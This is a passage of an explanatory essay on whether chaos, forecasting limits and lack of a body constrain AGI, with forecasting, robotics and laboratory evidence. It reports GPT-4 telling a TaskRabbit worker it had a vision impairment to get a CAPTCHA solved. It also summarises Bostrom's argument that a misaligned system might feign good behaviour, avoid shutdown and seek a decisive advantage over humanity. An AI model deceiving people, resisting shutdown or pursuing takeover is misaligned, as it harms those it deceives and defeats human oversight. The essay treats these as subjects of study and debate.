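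Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres and at least *L* = 5 centimetres from the others. The calculation compares two possible paths of the ball:

1. The paths start parallel, a tiny distance d*b* apart, and strike the curved edge of a disc at slightly different points.
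2. The angle of the surface differs between those points by d*θ*, which is at least d*b*/*R*.
3. The paths therefore leave the disc at an angle of 2d*θ* to each other.
4. By the time they reach the next disc, they are at least 2*L*/*R* = 5 times as far apart as before.

After *N* bounces, the uncertainty grows by a factor of at least 5^*N*. An initial uncertainty of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than a disc's radius, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. Fixing the starting position more precisely would not help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would make the ball's velocity less certain.

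Something similar may happen in fluids. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) argues that the random motion of molecules can affect the largest swirls in a turbulent flow within roughly the time those swirls take to rotate a few times.

The pinball example sets a firm limit on prediction, but there can still be a lot of room to improve before reaching it. Someone who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces, a quarter of the number that atomic precision allows. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras and more precisely made equipment might be better than people at predicting where the ball will be after eight bounces.

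### Which abilities chaos limits

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) lists abilities that chaos may limit, including the ability to carry out a long plan through a chain of precisely predicted events. In its example, an AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a long series of consequences that ends with the construction of dangerous nanofactories. The plan would almost certainly depend on a chaotic process at some point.

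Chaos also limits how well an AI could predict a particular person by simulating their brain. Where networks of neurons behave chaotically, their Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. Even if it were a full second, keeping the simulation accurate for one minute would require initial errors about 10^26 (*e*^60) times smaller than the largest tolerable error. An AI therefore could not reliably test messages on the simulation to find one that would persuade the real person.

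This does not make people unpredictable in every respect. Neurons can behave in non-chaotic ways, and nobody knows how much the chaos found in small networks affects behaviour. Chaotic systems can also have predictable statistics. A forecaster who cannot tell whether it will rain on a particular day next July may still know how often it rains in July. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems these statistics can also change unpredictably, in which case even this kind of forecast fails.

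### Plans that avoid unpredictable details

In the forum discussion of the AI Impacts essay, one commenter replied that a capable adviser could produce "plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Another pointed out that people already cope with chaos this way, by preparing for whatever weather comes. A builder who cannot forecast next winter's storms can still make a roof strong enough for almost any of them.

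Heninger's pinball essay notes that professional players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. In the forum discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reviewer quotes a claim that experts can keep a ball in play for days, until they get tired. If so, we can infer almost nothing about the highest possible score from the limit of 12 bounces.

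Strict limits on some predictions therefore still leave room for an agent to achieve far more than humans do. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually clever people, each thinking 100 times as fast as normal. It could not predict the weather for a given day next year, but it would be far more capable than any existing human organisation.

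*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also prove that people cannot plan. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the argument has to claim that people have already found most of the world's predictable structure. That claim is hard to show because it would also rule out much future human progress. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala also accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them.

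The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and that leaders may have been chosen partly for other qualities, such as charisma. It thinks Barak and Edelman may be right that extra intelligence gives a smaller advantage than many expect, but it doesn't think the advantage is close to zero.

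### Correcting errors as they appear

An agent that can keep intervening can also cope with chaos by repeatedly measuring the system and correcting it. If the corrections are a time *s* apart, the agent never needs a forecast longer than *s*, and an error *ε* left by one correction grows to only about *εe*^(*s*/*τ*) before the next.

Balancing a stick shows how this works. The stick is unstable rather than chaotic, but its errors also grow exponentially. For a metre-long stick, *τ* is about 0.26 seconds, so a tilt of a tenth of a degree can grow to 30 degrees in about 1.5 seconds. If a controller corrects the tilt 20 times a second, the tilt grows by only about a fifth between corrections, so the controller can keep the stick upright indefinitely without predicting its position ten seconds ahead.

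A machine's speed is a large advantage here. For a 10-centimetre stick, *τ* is only 0.08 seconds. If a person takes 0.2 seconds to react, the tilt may grow elevenfold in that time, while a machine that reacts in five milliseconds lets it grow by only 6 percent. A commenter on the pinball essay says that speed, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another, and gives the example of the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, which would escape within milliseconds without fast control systems to contain it.

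Feedback works only while the agent can observe the system and act on it with enough force. AI Impacts accepts that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but says that controlling it would require new adjustments every day. A person could interrupt an AI adviser's feedback by no longer talking to it. Some commenters suggested that if the AI's influence depended on repeated intervention, time away from it might be enough for that influence to fade.

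A tiny push can have enormous effects on a chaotic system, so other commenters thought that chaos could make a system easier to control. But an agent that pushes only once also has to know which push to make. If errors double every two days, the effect of a small push on the atmosphere could grow a billionfold in 60 days, unless it first reached the size of ordinary weather. The error in the agent's knowledge of the atmosphere would grow at the same rate, so the agent could change the weather two months later but could not choose what the new weather would be.

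Chaos limits an agent most when the agent has one chance to act, cannot correct the result and needs a precise outcome. If many outcomes are acceptable, the agent can choose an action that works in most of the ways events could unfold. Opponents can make planning harder by responding to the agent's actions or by making some of their choices at random.

### AI and physics-based weather forecasts

Weather forecasting directly tests whether better software can predict further ahead. Physics-based models use equations of motion and heat to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. GraphCast, developed by Google DeepMind, takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, predicts the state six hours later, and then uses its own output to predict the next one.

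In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues reported that GraphCast had smaller errors than the leading European physics-based forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. In 2024 Ilan Price and colleagues reported that GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts up to 15 days ahead, beat the European centre's comparable system on 97 percent of 1,320 measures. In 2025 Google reported that a newer model's five-day predictions of tropical cyclone paths were on average 140 kilometres closer to the actual paths than the European system's, and about as accurate as that system's predictions for three and a half days ahead.

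These results show that human-designed forecasting methods had not reached the limit of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. But a gain of a day and a half is modest, and these AI models still depend on physics-based systems to estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere from observations.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, claim that much longer forecasts are possible. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020, compared its forecasts with the actual weather, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This lowered the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set of 61 cases, the adjusted forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary ones at five, and they retained some skill until day 33.

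Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used knowledge of the later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the starting conditions. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the average reduction in its error peaked at 21 percent on day four. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted GraphCast itself and left the starting conditions alone. This improved its forecasts by a similar amount, so we cannot tell from a better fit which of the two was wrong.

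AI models may also leave out the process behind Lorenz's limit. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial differences between pairs of forecasts 1,000 times smaller. Small-scale errors then grew rapidly in physics-based models, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather. A long forecast inside such a model is therefore weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable for as long. Vonich and Hakim also leave open whether anyone could find suitable starting conditions in time to use them.

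### Forecasts of world events

No one has a reliable estimate of how fast errors grow in forecasts of elections, wars or markets, so the formula cannot be used to calculate how far ahead these are predictable. Researchers instead compare forecasters by their Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

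In 2024 Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced ForecastBench, which tests language models on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Lower scores are better. On a set of 200 questions, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.096, members of the public 0.121 and the best model 0.122. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported scores adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, with superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.101. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028.

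This comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters' score came from the 2024 questions, so comparing it with later models' scores depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. For questions taken from prediction markets, some models also received the current market price and could score well by staying close to it. Stronger models have appeared since, so the 2025 scores do not show who is ahead now.

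In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus contest with hundreds of entrants and 60 questions. Luck can strongly affect the rankings in a single contest of that size, but the result suggests that an AI system could already compete with skilled people.

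Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI's effects to be gradual, predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The scores above neither confirm nor refute this. Even if models match superforecasters, both might be far from the best possible score. If the available evidence gives an event a probability *p*, no forecaster can expect to score better than *p*(1 − *p*). Nobody knows whether a score of 0.081 is about the best possible, as it would be if every event had a 9 percent chance of happening, or poor, as it would be if better use of the evidence could settle most questions in advance.

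Differences between people suggest that ordinary human forecasting, at least, is well below the limit of possible accuracy. *Superforecasting* (Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, 2015) reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Feedback also affects performance. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed weather forecasters among the experts who perform well, and intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among those who perform poorly. Weather forecasters face similar problems every day and soon learn whether they were right. Analysts who rarely get such feedback may be missing patterns that a program could learn from thousands of past cases.

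The case that forecasting accuracy is already near its limit is stronger for distant events. Tetlock found in earlier research that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast events about five years away. But this does not show whether such events are inherently unpredictable or the experts lacked good methods. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests have not run long enough to test AI on forecasts that far ahead.

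## Acting in the world without a human body

People act through their bodies, which can be in only one place at a time, get tired, need sleep, suffer injuries and eventually die. A program has no body of its own and needs machines or people for everything it does outside a computer. Its dependence on physical means is different in kind from a person's, though the shared-limits argument treats that dependence as a limit they share.

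### Bodily limits and their counterparts

Few of the body's limits apply directly to a program, though most have some counterpart.

| Human limit | Does a program have it? | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| One place at a time | No. Copies can work in many places, and one program can control many machines. | Each robot is still in one place, and signals take time to reach it. |
| Fatigue | No. Long hours do not wear out a program's skills. | Accuracy can fall as the context window fills, but an operator can start again with an empty one. |
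| Sleep | No. | Maintenance and power cuts interrupt the work. |
| Injury | Partly. Hardware fails and files become corrupted. | A backup restores the program but does not repair a broken robot. |
| Lifespan | No fixed one. | Developers withdraw old models, often within a few years, and machines wear out. |

A program that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a person with a 40-hour job. A 40-year career at 1,800 hours a year comes to 72,000 hours. A thousand copies of the program would work that many hours in three days, although copies with fixed weights would learn far less from them than a person does. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an advanced AI could control many kinds of body, including swarms of robots spread over large distances, much as a person can operate different vehicles and tools, but it would depend on chips and electricity.

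The human body also has advantages. People have two dexterous hands and a good sense of touch, and can climb stairs, open jars and repair pipes without new equipment for each task. A program has to get each of these abilities from a machine or from a person willing to help.

### Dreyfus and Fjelland on the need for a body

Some philosophers argue that intelligence requires a body. If they are right, a bodiless AGI could not exist, so the question of how far it could surpass people does not arise.

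The best-known version comes from Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people perceive a whole situation before they pick out its details. For example, someone who expects water but drinks milk by mistake tastes neither for a moment, because people use their expectations to make sense of what they taste. Computers of the time instead used explicit rules to build up a picture from separate facts. Dreyfus thought this could never work in everyday life, where any fact might turn out to matter and no rule could determine in advance which ones would.

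He thought people avoid this problem through bodily skill. Someone learning to dance follows rules slowly and awkwardly, until the body takes over and the dancer no longer consults them. In Dreyfus's view, recognising a face or a spoken sentence is a skill of the same sort, and the body contributes three things to it:

- a partly vague expectation of what will come next
- a sense of the whole, which gives the details their meaning
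- the ability to transfer a skill from one sense or limb to another, as when someone recognises a rough surface by hand, by foot or by sight.

Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial agent with a body, if they used parts sufficiently like those of a human being. He did not claim that only living things could be intelligent, but he doubted that a digital computer could control such an agent.

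Ragnar Fjelland's *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020) revived the argument after the success of neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo handles tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. But he says it does so only in an idealised world, unlike the one people live in.

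Fjelland's main argument is that computers cannot intervene to find causes because they "are not in the world". He says they do not grow up, belong to a culture or act. A correlation alone does not reveal a cause, so someone has to change one thing and see what happens to another. His example is the physician John Snow, who studied cholera in London around 1850. There were 315 deaths per 10,000 households supplied by one water company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by another. Fjelland recounts that the epidemic ended after Snow sealed a suspect pump, though historians note that it was already declining.

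He also tried Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won a yearly prize for the most human-like program. He asked whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. The chatbot answered correctly but called the question dumb. When he asked why, it replied with unrelated remarks, though he says any child could have explained.

The argument about causes has two weaknesses. First, Fjelland himself mentions research on smoking, where an experiment would have taken decades. Researchers established the cause without an experiment by comparing people who had lung cancer with people who did not. Second, a program can intervene in anything it controls, even without a human body. A website that randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page is running a controlled experiment. Fjelland's point therefore applies to programs that only receive data, not to computers in general.

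### Substitutes for a body

The roboticist Oliver Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, questions the distinction between intelligence with a body and intelligence without one. Every computation happens in some physical thing, whether a brain or a chip, and the brain is part of the body. He agrees that the rest of the body contributes too, as when the retina processes images before the signals reach the brain, but he treats this as another form of computation. Different forms have the same power in principle, though each makes some problems much easier in practice. On this view, an engineer could replace what the body does with a different mechanism, though doing the same work that way might be much harder. Brock also argues that intelligence arises from an agent's interaction with its surroundings, so his argument does not show that a program could be intelligent without such interaction.

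Cameras, microphones and robots provide such interaction directly. Simulation can provide some of it more cheaply. In 2019 OpenAI trained a network entirely in simulation to control a robot hand. The training lasted the equivalent of about 13,000 years and randomly varied details such as friction and the size of the objects. The real hand could then turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while a separate program worked out which turns to make. The hand finished 60 percent of attempts that needed 15 turns, but only 20 percent of the hardest, which needed 26.

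Human records are another substitute for a body, because billions of people have written about what they saw, touched and did. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat defended this idea with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and had never used her hands, yet she was eloquent and widely read, because people had read books aloud to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body with a front and a back, and that she could move it and feel things through it. The case shows that someone can learn a great deal about the world with very little ability to act on it, but it does not show that a body contributes nothing.

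Language models allow a more direct test. Raja Marjieh and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4's similarity ratings for pairs of colours and pairs of musical pitches correlated well with people's ratings, although the model had only descriptions of them. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,400 words. The models agreed closely with people about qualities such as emotional tone, less closely about sight and smell, and least about actions of the hands, feet and other parts of the body. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual qualities. Written records therefore seem to replace some kinds of bodily experience better than others, and to do worst where movement matters.

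### The evidence from present models

Later systems have tested two of Dreyfus's predictions. He thought further progress on machines that type out speech was unlikely. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported a program that got 5.9 percent of words wrong in recorded telephone conversations, about the same as professional transcribers. He also thought the outlook for a robot that could play table tennis was "not very promising", because the computer would have to finish its calculations before the ball arrived. In 2024 Google DeepMind described a robot that won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat every beginner and just over half of the intermediate players, but lost every match against advanced ones.

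Both systems run on digital computers, so Dreyfus underestimated what such machines could do. But he was partly right about how they would work, because programs built from explicit rules never mastered speech or vision. Developers succeeded by letting networks learn from examples, which is closer to how he thought people acquire skills.

Fjelland's chatbot test is also out of date. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time and decide which was which. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a particular persona, and 36 percent of the time in a similar test without the persona.

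The evidence on whether language models can identify causes is more mixed. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could say which of two things, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other in 97 percent of cases. But when Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave models from the same year correlations between unnamed quantities and asked what caused what, the models did little better than chance. This suggests that they mostly drew on causes that people had already discovered and written down.

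Most of what language models know comes from people who had bodies, as a defender of the embodiment argument can point out. But this defense gives up the claim that each intelligent system needs a body of its own. According to Genewein and colleagues, models without bodies had by late 2026 produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. If such work does not count as human-like intelligence, then lacking that kind of intelligence does not much limit what a program can do.

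A weaker form of the argument is more convincing. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. People learn many physical skills by practice and never describe them in full, so a program cannot learn these skills from text and must practise too.

### The pace of the physical world

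Even a program with perfect control of its machines would have to wait for physical processes. Human cells in a laboratory dish typically divide about once a day, so growing a million cells into a billion takes about ten days, however clever the person or program in charge. Engineers usually wait 28 days after pouring concrete to test its strength. Turning a silicon wafer into chips takes around three months, and building the factory usually takes several years.

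An AGI cannot change these rates by thinking, but it can sometimes find a way around them. A biologist who starts with 32 million cells needs only five doublings to reach a billion. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, so an experiment that works in bacteria can finish much sooner. Chemists speed up many reactions by heating them, but too much heat destroys the product. The material still limits how much time each of these changes can save.

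Genewein and colleagues describe an "Embodied Bottleneck" that could slow the path from AGI to superintelligence. The bottleneck applies only if the abstraction barrier is real and superintelligence requires basic new concepts. An AI would then have to form these concepts from raw observations and check them against reality. It could propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but to confirm them it would have to wait for reactions to run and equipment to move. Intelligence would then grow at the pace of experimental science rather than computing.

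The bottleneck would slow some fields more than others. A mathematician or programmer can test an idea on a computer, but someone who designs a better chip eventually has to manufacture it.

Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks more generally how much extra intelligence helps with a task. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five factors that can limit the returns to intelligence in the same way:

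- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and conversations with people all take time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Better reasoning extends predictions of a chaotic system only slightly.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow down even useful changes.
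- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these limits to constrain a superhuman system heavily at first and less over time. For example, the system might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that these limits would leave it with little to contribute.

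His main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. In support, he points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that many could have come earlier. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

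This supports the view that some delays come from a shortage of ideas rather than slow experiments. The tenfold figure is still a guess by the head of a company that sells AI. Researchers who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and more money. An idea that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of thousands that looked equally promising at the time.

### A project with ten months of experiments

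Suppose a project needs 10 months of thinking and 10 months of experiments, and neither can overlap with the other. If thinking becomes *k* times faster, the project takes

10/*k* + 10 months.

At *k* = 100 this takes 10.1 months instead of 20. Thinking a million times faster would save only another three days because, as in Amdahl's law, the part that has not become faster limits the overall speedup.

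But the experiments could change. Suppose the 10 months consist of ten one-month experiments. The table shows what effect different changes would have once thinking is 100 times faster.

| Change to the experiments | Time for experiments | Time for the project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 10.1 months | 2 |
| Better planning makes half of them unnecessary | 5 months | 5.1 months | 3.9 |
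| Two rounds, with five at a time | 2 months | 2.1 months | 9.5 |
| All ten at once | 1 month | 1.1 months | 18 |
| All ten at once, with a method that takes a week | 1 week | About 10 days | 60 |

Running experiments side by side requires more laboratories, materials and staff. If each result determines what to try next, it saves time only if the laboratory starts experiments before knowing whether it will need them. Suppose a project takes ten experiments in sequence, each lasting a month, and each has two possible results that call for different next experiments. To finish in one month, the laboratory would have to run all 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 experiments it might need, instead of ten.

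Good predictions can reduce this cost. A planner who predicts each result correctly 90 percent of the time could run the ten most likely experiments at once. Their results remain useful up to and including the first surprise. On average, the month would then yield

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.5

useful experiments instead of one. People can plan like this too, but a program that predicted results better would gain more. The method does not work when an experiment needs a physical product of the one before, such as a line of altered cells.

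The shared-limits argument is therefore strong when a project is mostly slow experiments in a fixed order, because people and programs have to wait for the same experiments. The argument weakens as more of the project consists of thinking, or as better planning changes which experiments the project needs.

### Software, robots and automated laboratories

A program acts most directly through software. It can send messages, move money, order goods and operate machines connected to a network. OSWorld, a test introduced in 2024, measures how often a model completes tasks on an ordinary computer with a screen, mouse and keyboard. The best model then completed 12 percent of the tasks, while people completed 72 percent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4.

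These tasks are short, and whole jobs are harder. The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings. At its release in October 2025, the best AI agent produced acceptable work for 2.5 percent of the projects. Much stronger models have appeared since. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which OpenAI's models found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Each flaw could give an ordinary user greater control over the computer. The models also drafted the repairs.

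Robots' performance varies widely by task, and driving is among their greatest successes. In 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo published a study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than it estimated human drivers would have had over the same distance. The study is the company's own and covers only a few American cities.

Housework is much harder for robots, because homes vary and the objects in them bend, spill and break. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 simulated household tasks, scored 26 percent, including partial credit. Errors also compound over long chores. A robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 20-step chore only 36 percent of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. At 99 percent per step, it would finish 82 percent of the time.

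In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that letting robots learn from their own attempts and from human corrections roughly halved their failures on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry. Robots still have far less recorded experience to learn from than language models do, because nobody has collected recordings of movement on the scale of the internet's text. But once one robot has learned a skill, an operator can copy that skill to every robot of the same type.

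Automated laboratories avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the equipment and materials in fixed places. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described A-Lab, in which robots work day and night, mixing powders, heating them and measuring the results, while software chooses the next recipe. They reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. In 2024 Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists replied that the software had misread many of the measurements used to identify the products, and that none of the materials was new.

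In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment. GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a protein without living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. They tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of the protein by 40 percent. This setup is close to ideal for a fast planner, because each round could test thousands of mixtures at once. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines.

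### Paying or persuading people

A program can also act through people, as managers do. Amodei compares such a program to the head of a laboratory, who tells graduate students which experiments to run. The program can then use human hands and much of the skill that robots lack, but the work proceeds at human speed. The people can also refuse, ask questions or make mistakes.

In an early case from 2023, researchers tested whether GPT-4 could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. With the researchers' help, the model contacted a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

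Running a business takes more than one successful request. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and asked Andon Labs staff to fill the shelves. It lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. At one point it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic reported in December that newer models had mostly stopped losing money.

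These cases show that people will do physical work for a program, but they do not give a general success rate. The rate would depend on the task, the pay and whether the workers already had the necessary skill. Experiments on persuasion instead measure how often people change their minds or give money.

### A trial of advice for laboratory novices

Biology is a good test of whether advice can replace manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

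The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions, over eight weeks in mid-2025, to complete five tasks. Three formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a gene-therapy virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques. They had a fully equipped laboratory but had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

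| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the core sequence could easily be due to chance. The difference in the cell-growing task among all participants fell just short of statistical significance, but the group with language models succeeded about six days sooner. Its members also got further on average in every task. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, 21 of the steps were completed by a larger share of this group. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

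Part of the problem was that the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, though they gave usable instructions for growing cells. Participants with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Novices often cannot tell when an answer is wrong. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like.

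The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It does not show that the models had no effect, because so few people in either group completed the core sequence that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group to succeed, so they overestimated both the novices and the benefit of the models.

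The results could understate what a program can achieve through people, since newer models may give more accurate advice and users may become better at asking for it. They could also overstate it, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and separated the work into distinct tasks, so participants did not have to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. A program with money could hire a technician who already had the manual skill, but all the participants were beginners, so the trial did not test how much a model's advice would help someone like that.

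## Whether a limited system can still be dangerous

An AGI cannot be omnipotent, because logic, physics and ignorance limit it as they limit people. But an agent does not have to be omnipotent, or nearly so, to cause a catastrophe, so these limits alone do not rule out a catastrophic threat, though some people conclude that they do. Joseph Stalin had one body, needed sleep and knew little of what went on in most of his country, yet his policies killed millions of people. The 1918 influenza virus had no intelligence and killed tens of millions.

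These cases show that limited agents can do enormous harm, but not that an AGI would. Stalin commanded a state, and the virus could copy itself inside human bodies. An AGI would need its own source of power, and would have to use it harmfully, either deliberately or by accident. One commenter on the AI Impacts essay about omniscience thought it had conflated what a superintelligence could not do with how its abilities would compare with people's. The danger depends mainly on how an AGI compares with people, since people would have to stop it.

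### The argument from relative advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take control of the world. This advantage is relative to rivals, so an agent can have it without being close to any physical or logical limit.

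Bostrom argues that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A system whose goals conflicted with people's might therefore behave well until it was strong enough to win. He also thinks a large advantage in one field could lead to advantages in others. For example, a system very good at breaking into computers could take over more hardware, then use it for research or to earn money.

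As Sotala explains, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective one consists of many smaller minds that together outperform existing organisations, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. None of these requires unlimited computation or complete information.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, even though nobody can say how. They note that someone playing against Stockfish, a leading chess program, cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win.

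The Elo rating system shows how large an advantage a chess player needs. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |
| 800 points | 99% |

The Elo formula predicts the result of a chess game using only the difference between the two players' ratings. A player rated 800 points higher wins almost every game, even if both players are far from perfect. A limit on the stronger player therefore protects the weaker one only if it keeps the gap between them small.

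But chess players start with equal forces. Any competent player can beat a program that starts with too few pieces. An AGI might start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies opposing it, so better strategy would not guarantee that it wins.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity to the Aztecs, who faced Spanish weapons they had no reason to expect. The example supports their claim that a side can lose to methods it does not understand. But better weapons and strategy were only part of the reason a small Spanish force defeated a much larger society. Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population.

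### Sotala on expertise

Sotala tries to estimate how large an AI's advantage could be by looking at research on human experts. He treats capability as the ability to learn, from little data, which actions best further a goal. Experts do this partly by recognising familiar situations and partly by simulating the results of possible actions.

Sotala cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations are small, usually involving about three causes and six steps. In one of Klein's examples, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. His prediction was partly wrong because the government closed unproductive factories more cautiously than it had promised. Less skilled experts could name only two of the three factors and relied mostly on their political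 views.

Klein suspects that working memory sets this limit. Computer models can already include tens of thousands of variables, though combining many different kinds of model in one simulation would take much more computation. Sotala suggests that an AI could investigate each possible cause in a separate process and combine the results in another. People can divide a question in the same way, but they share background knowledge and findings much more slowly.

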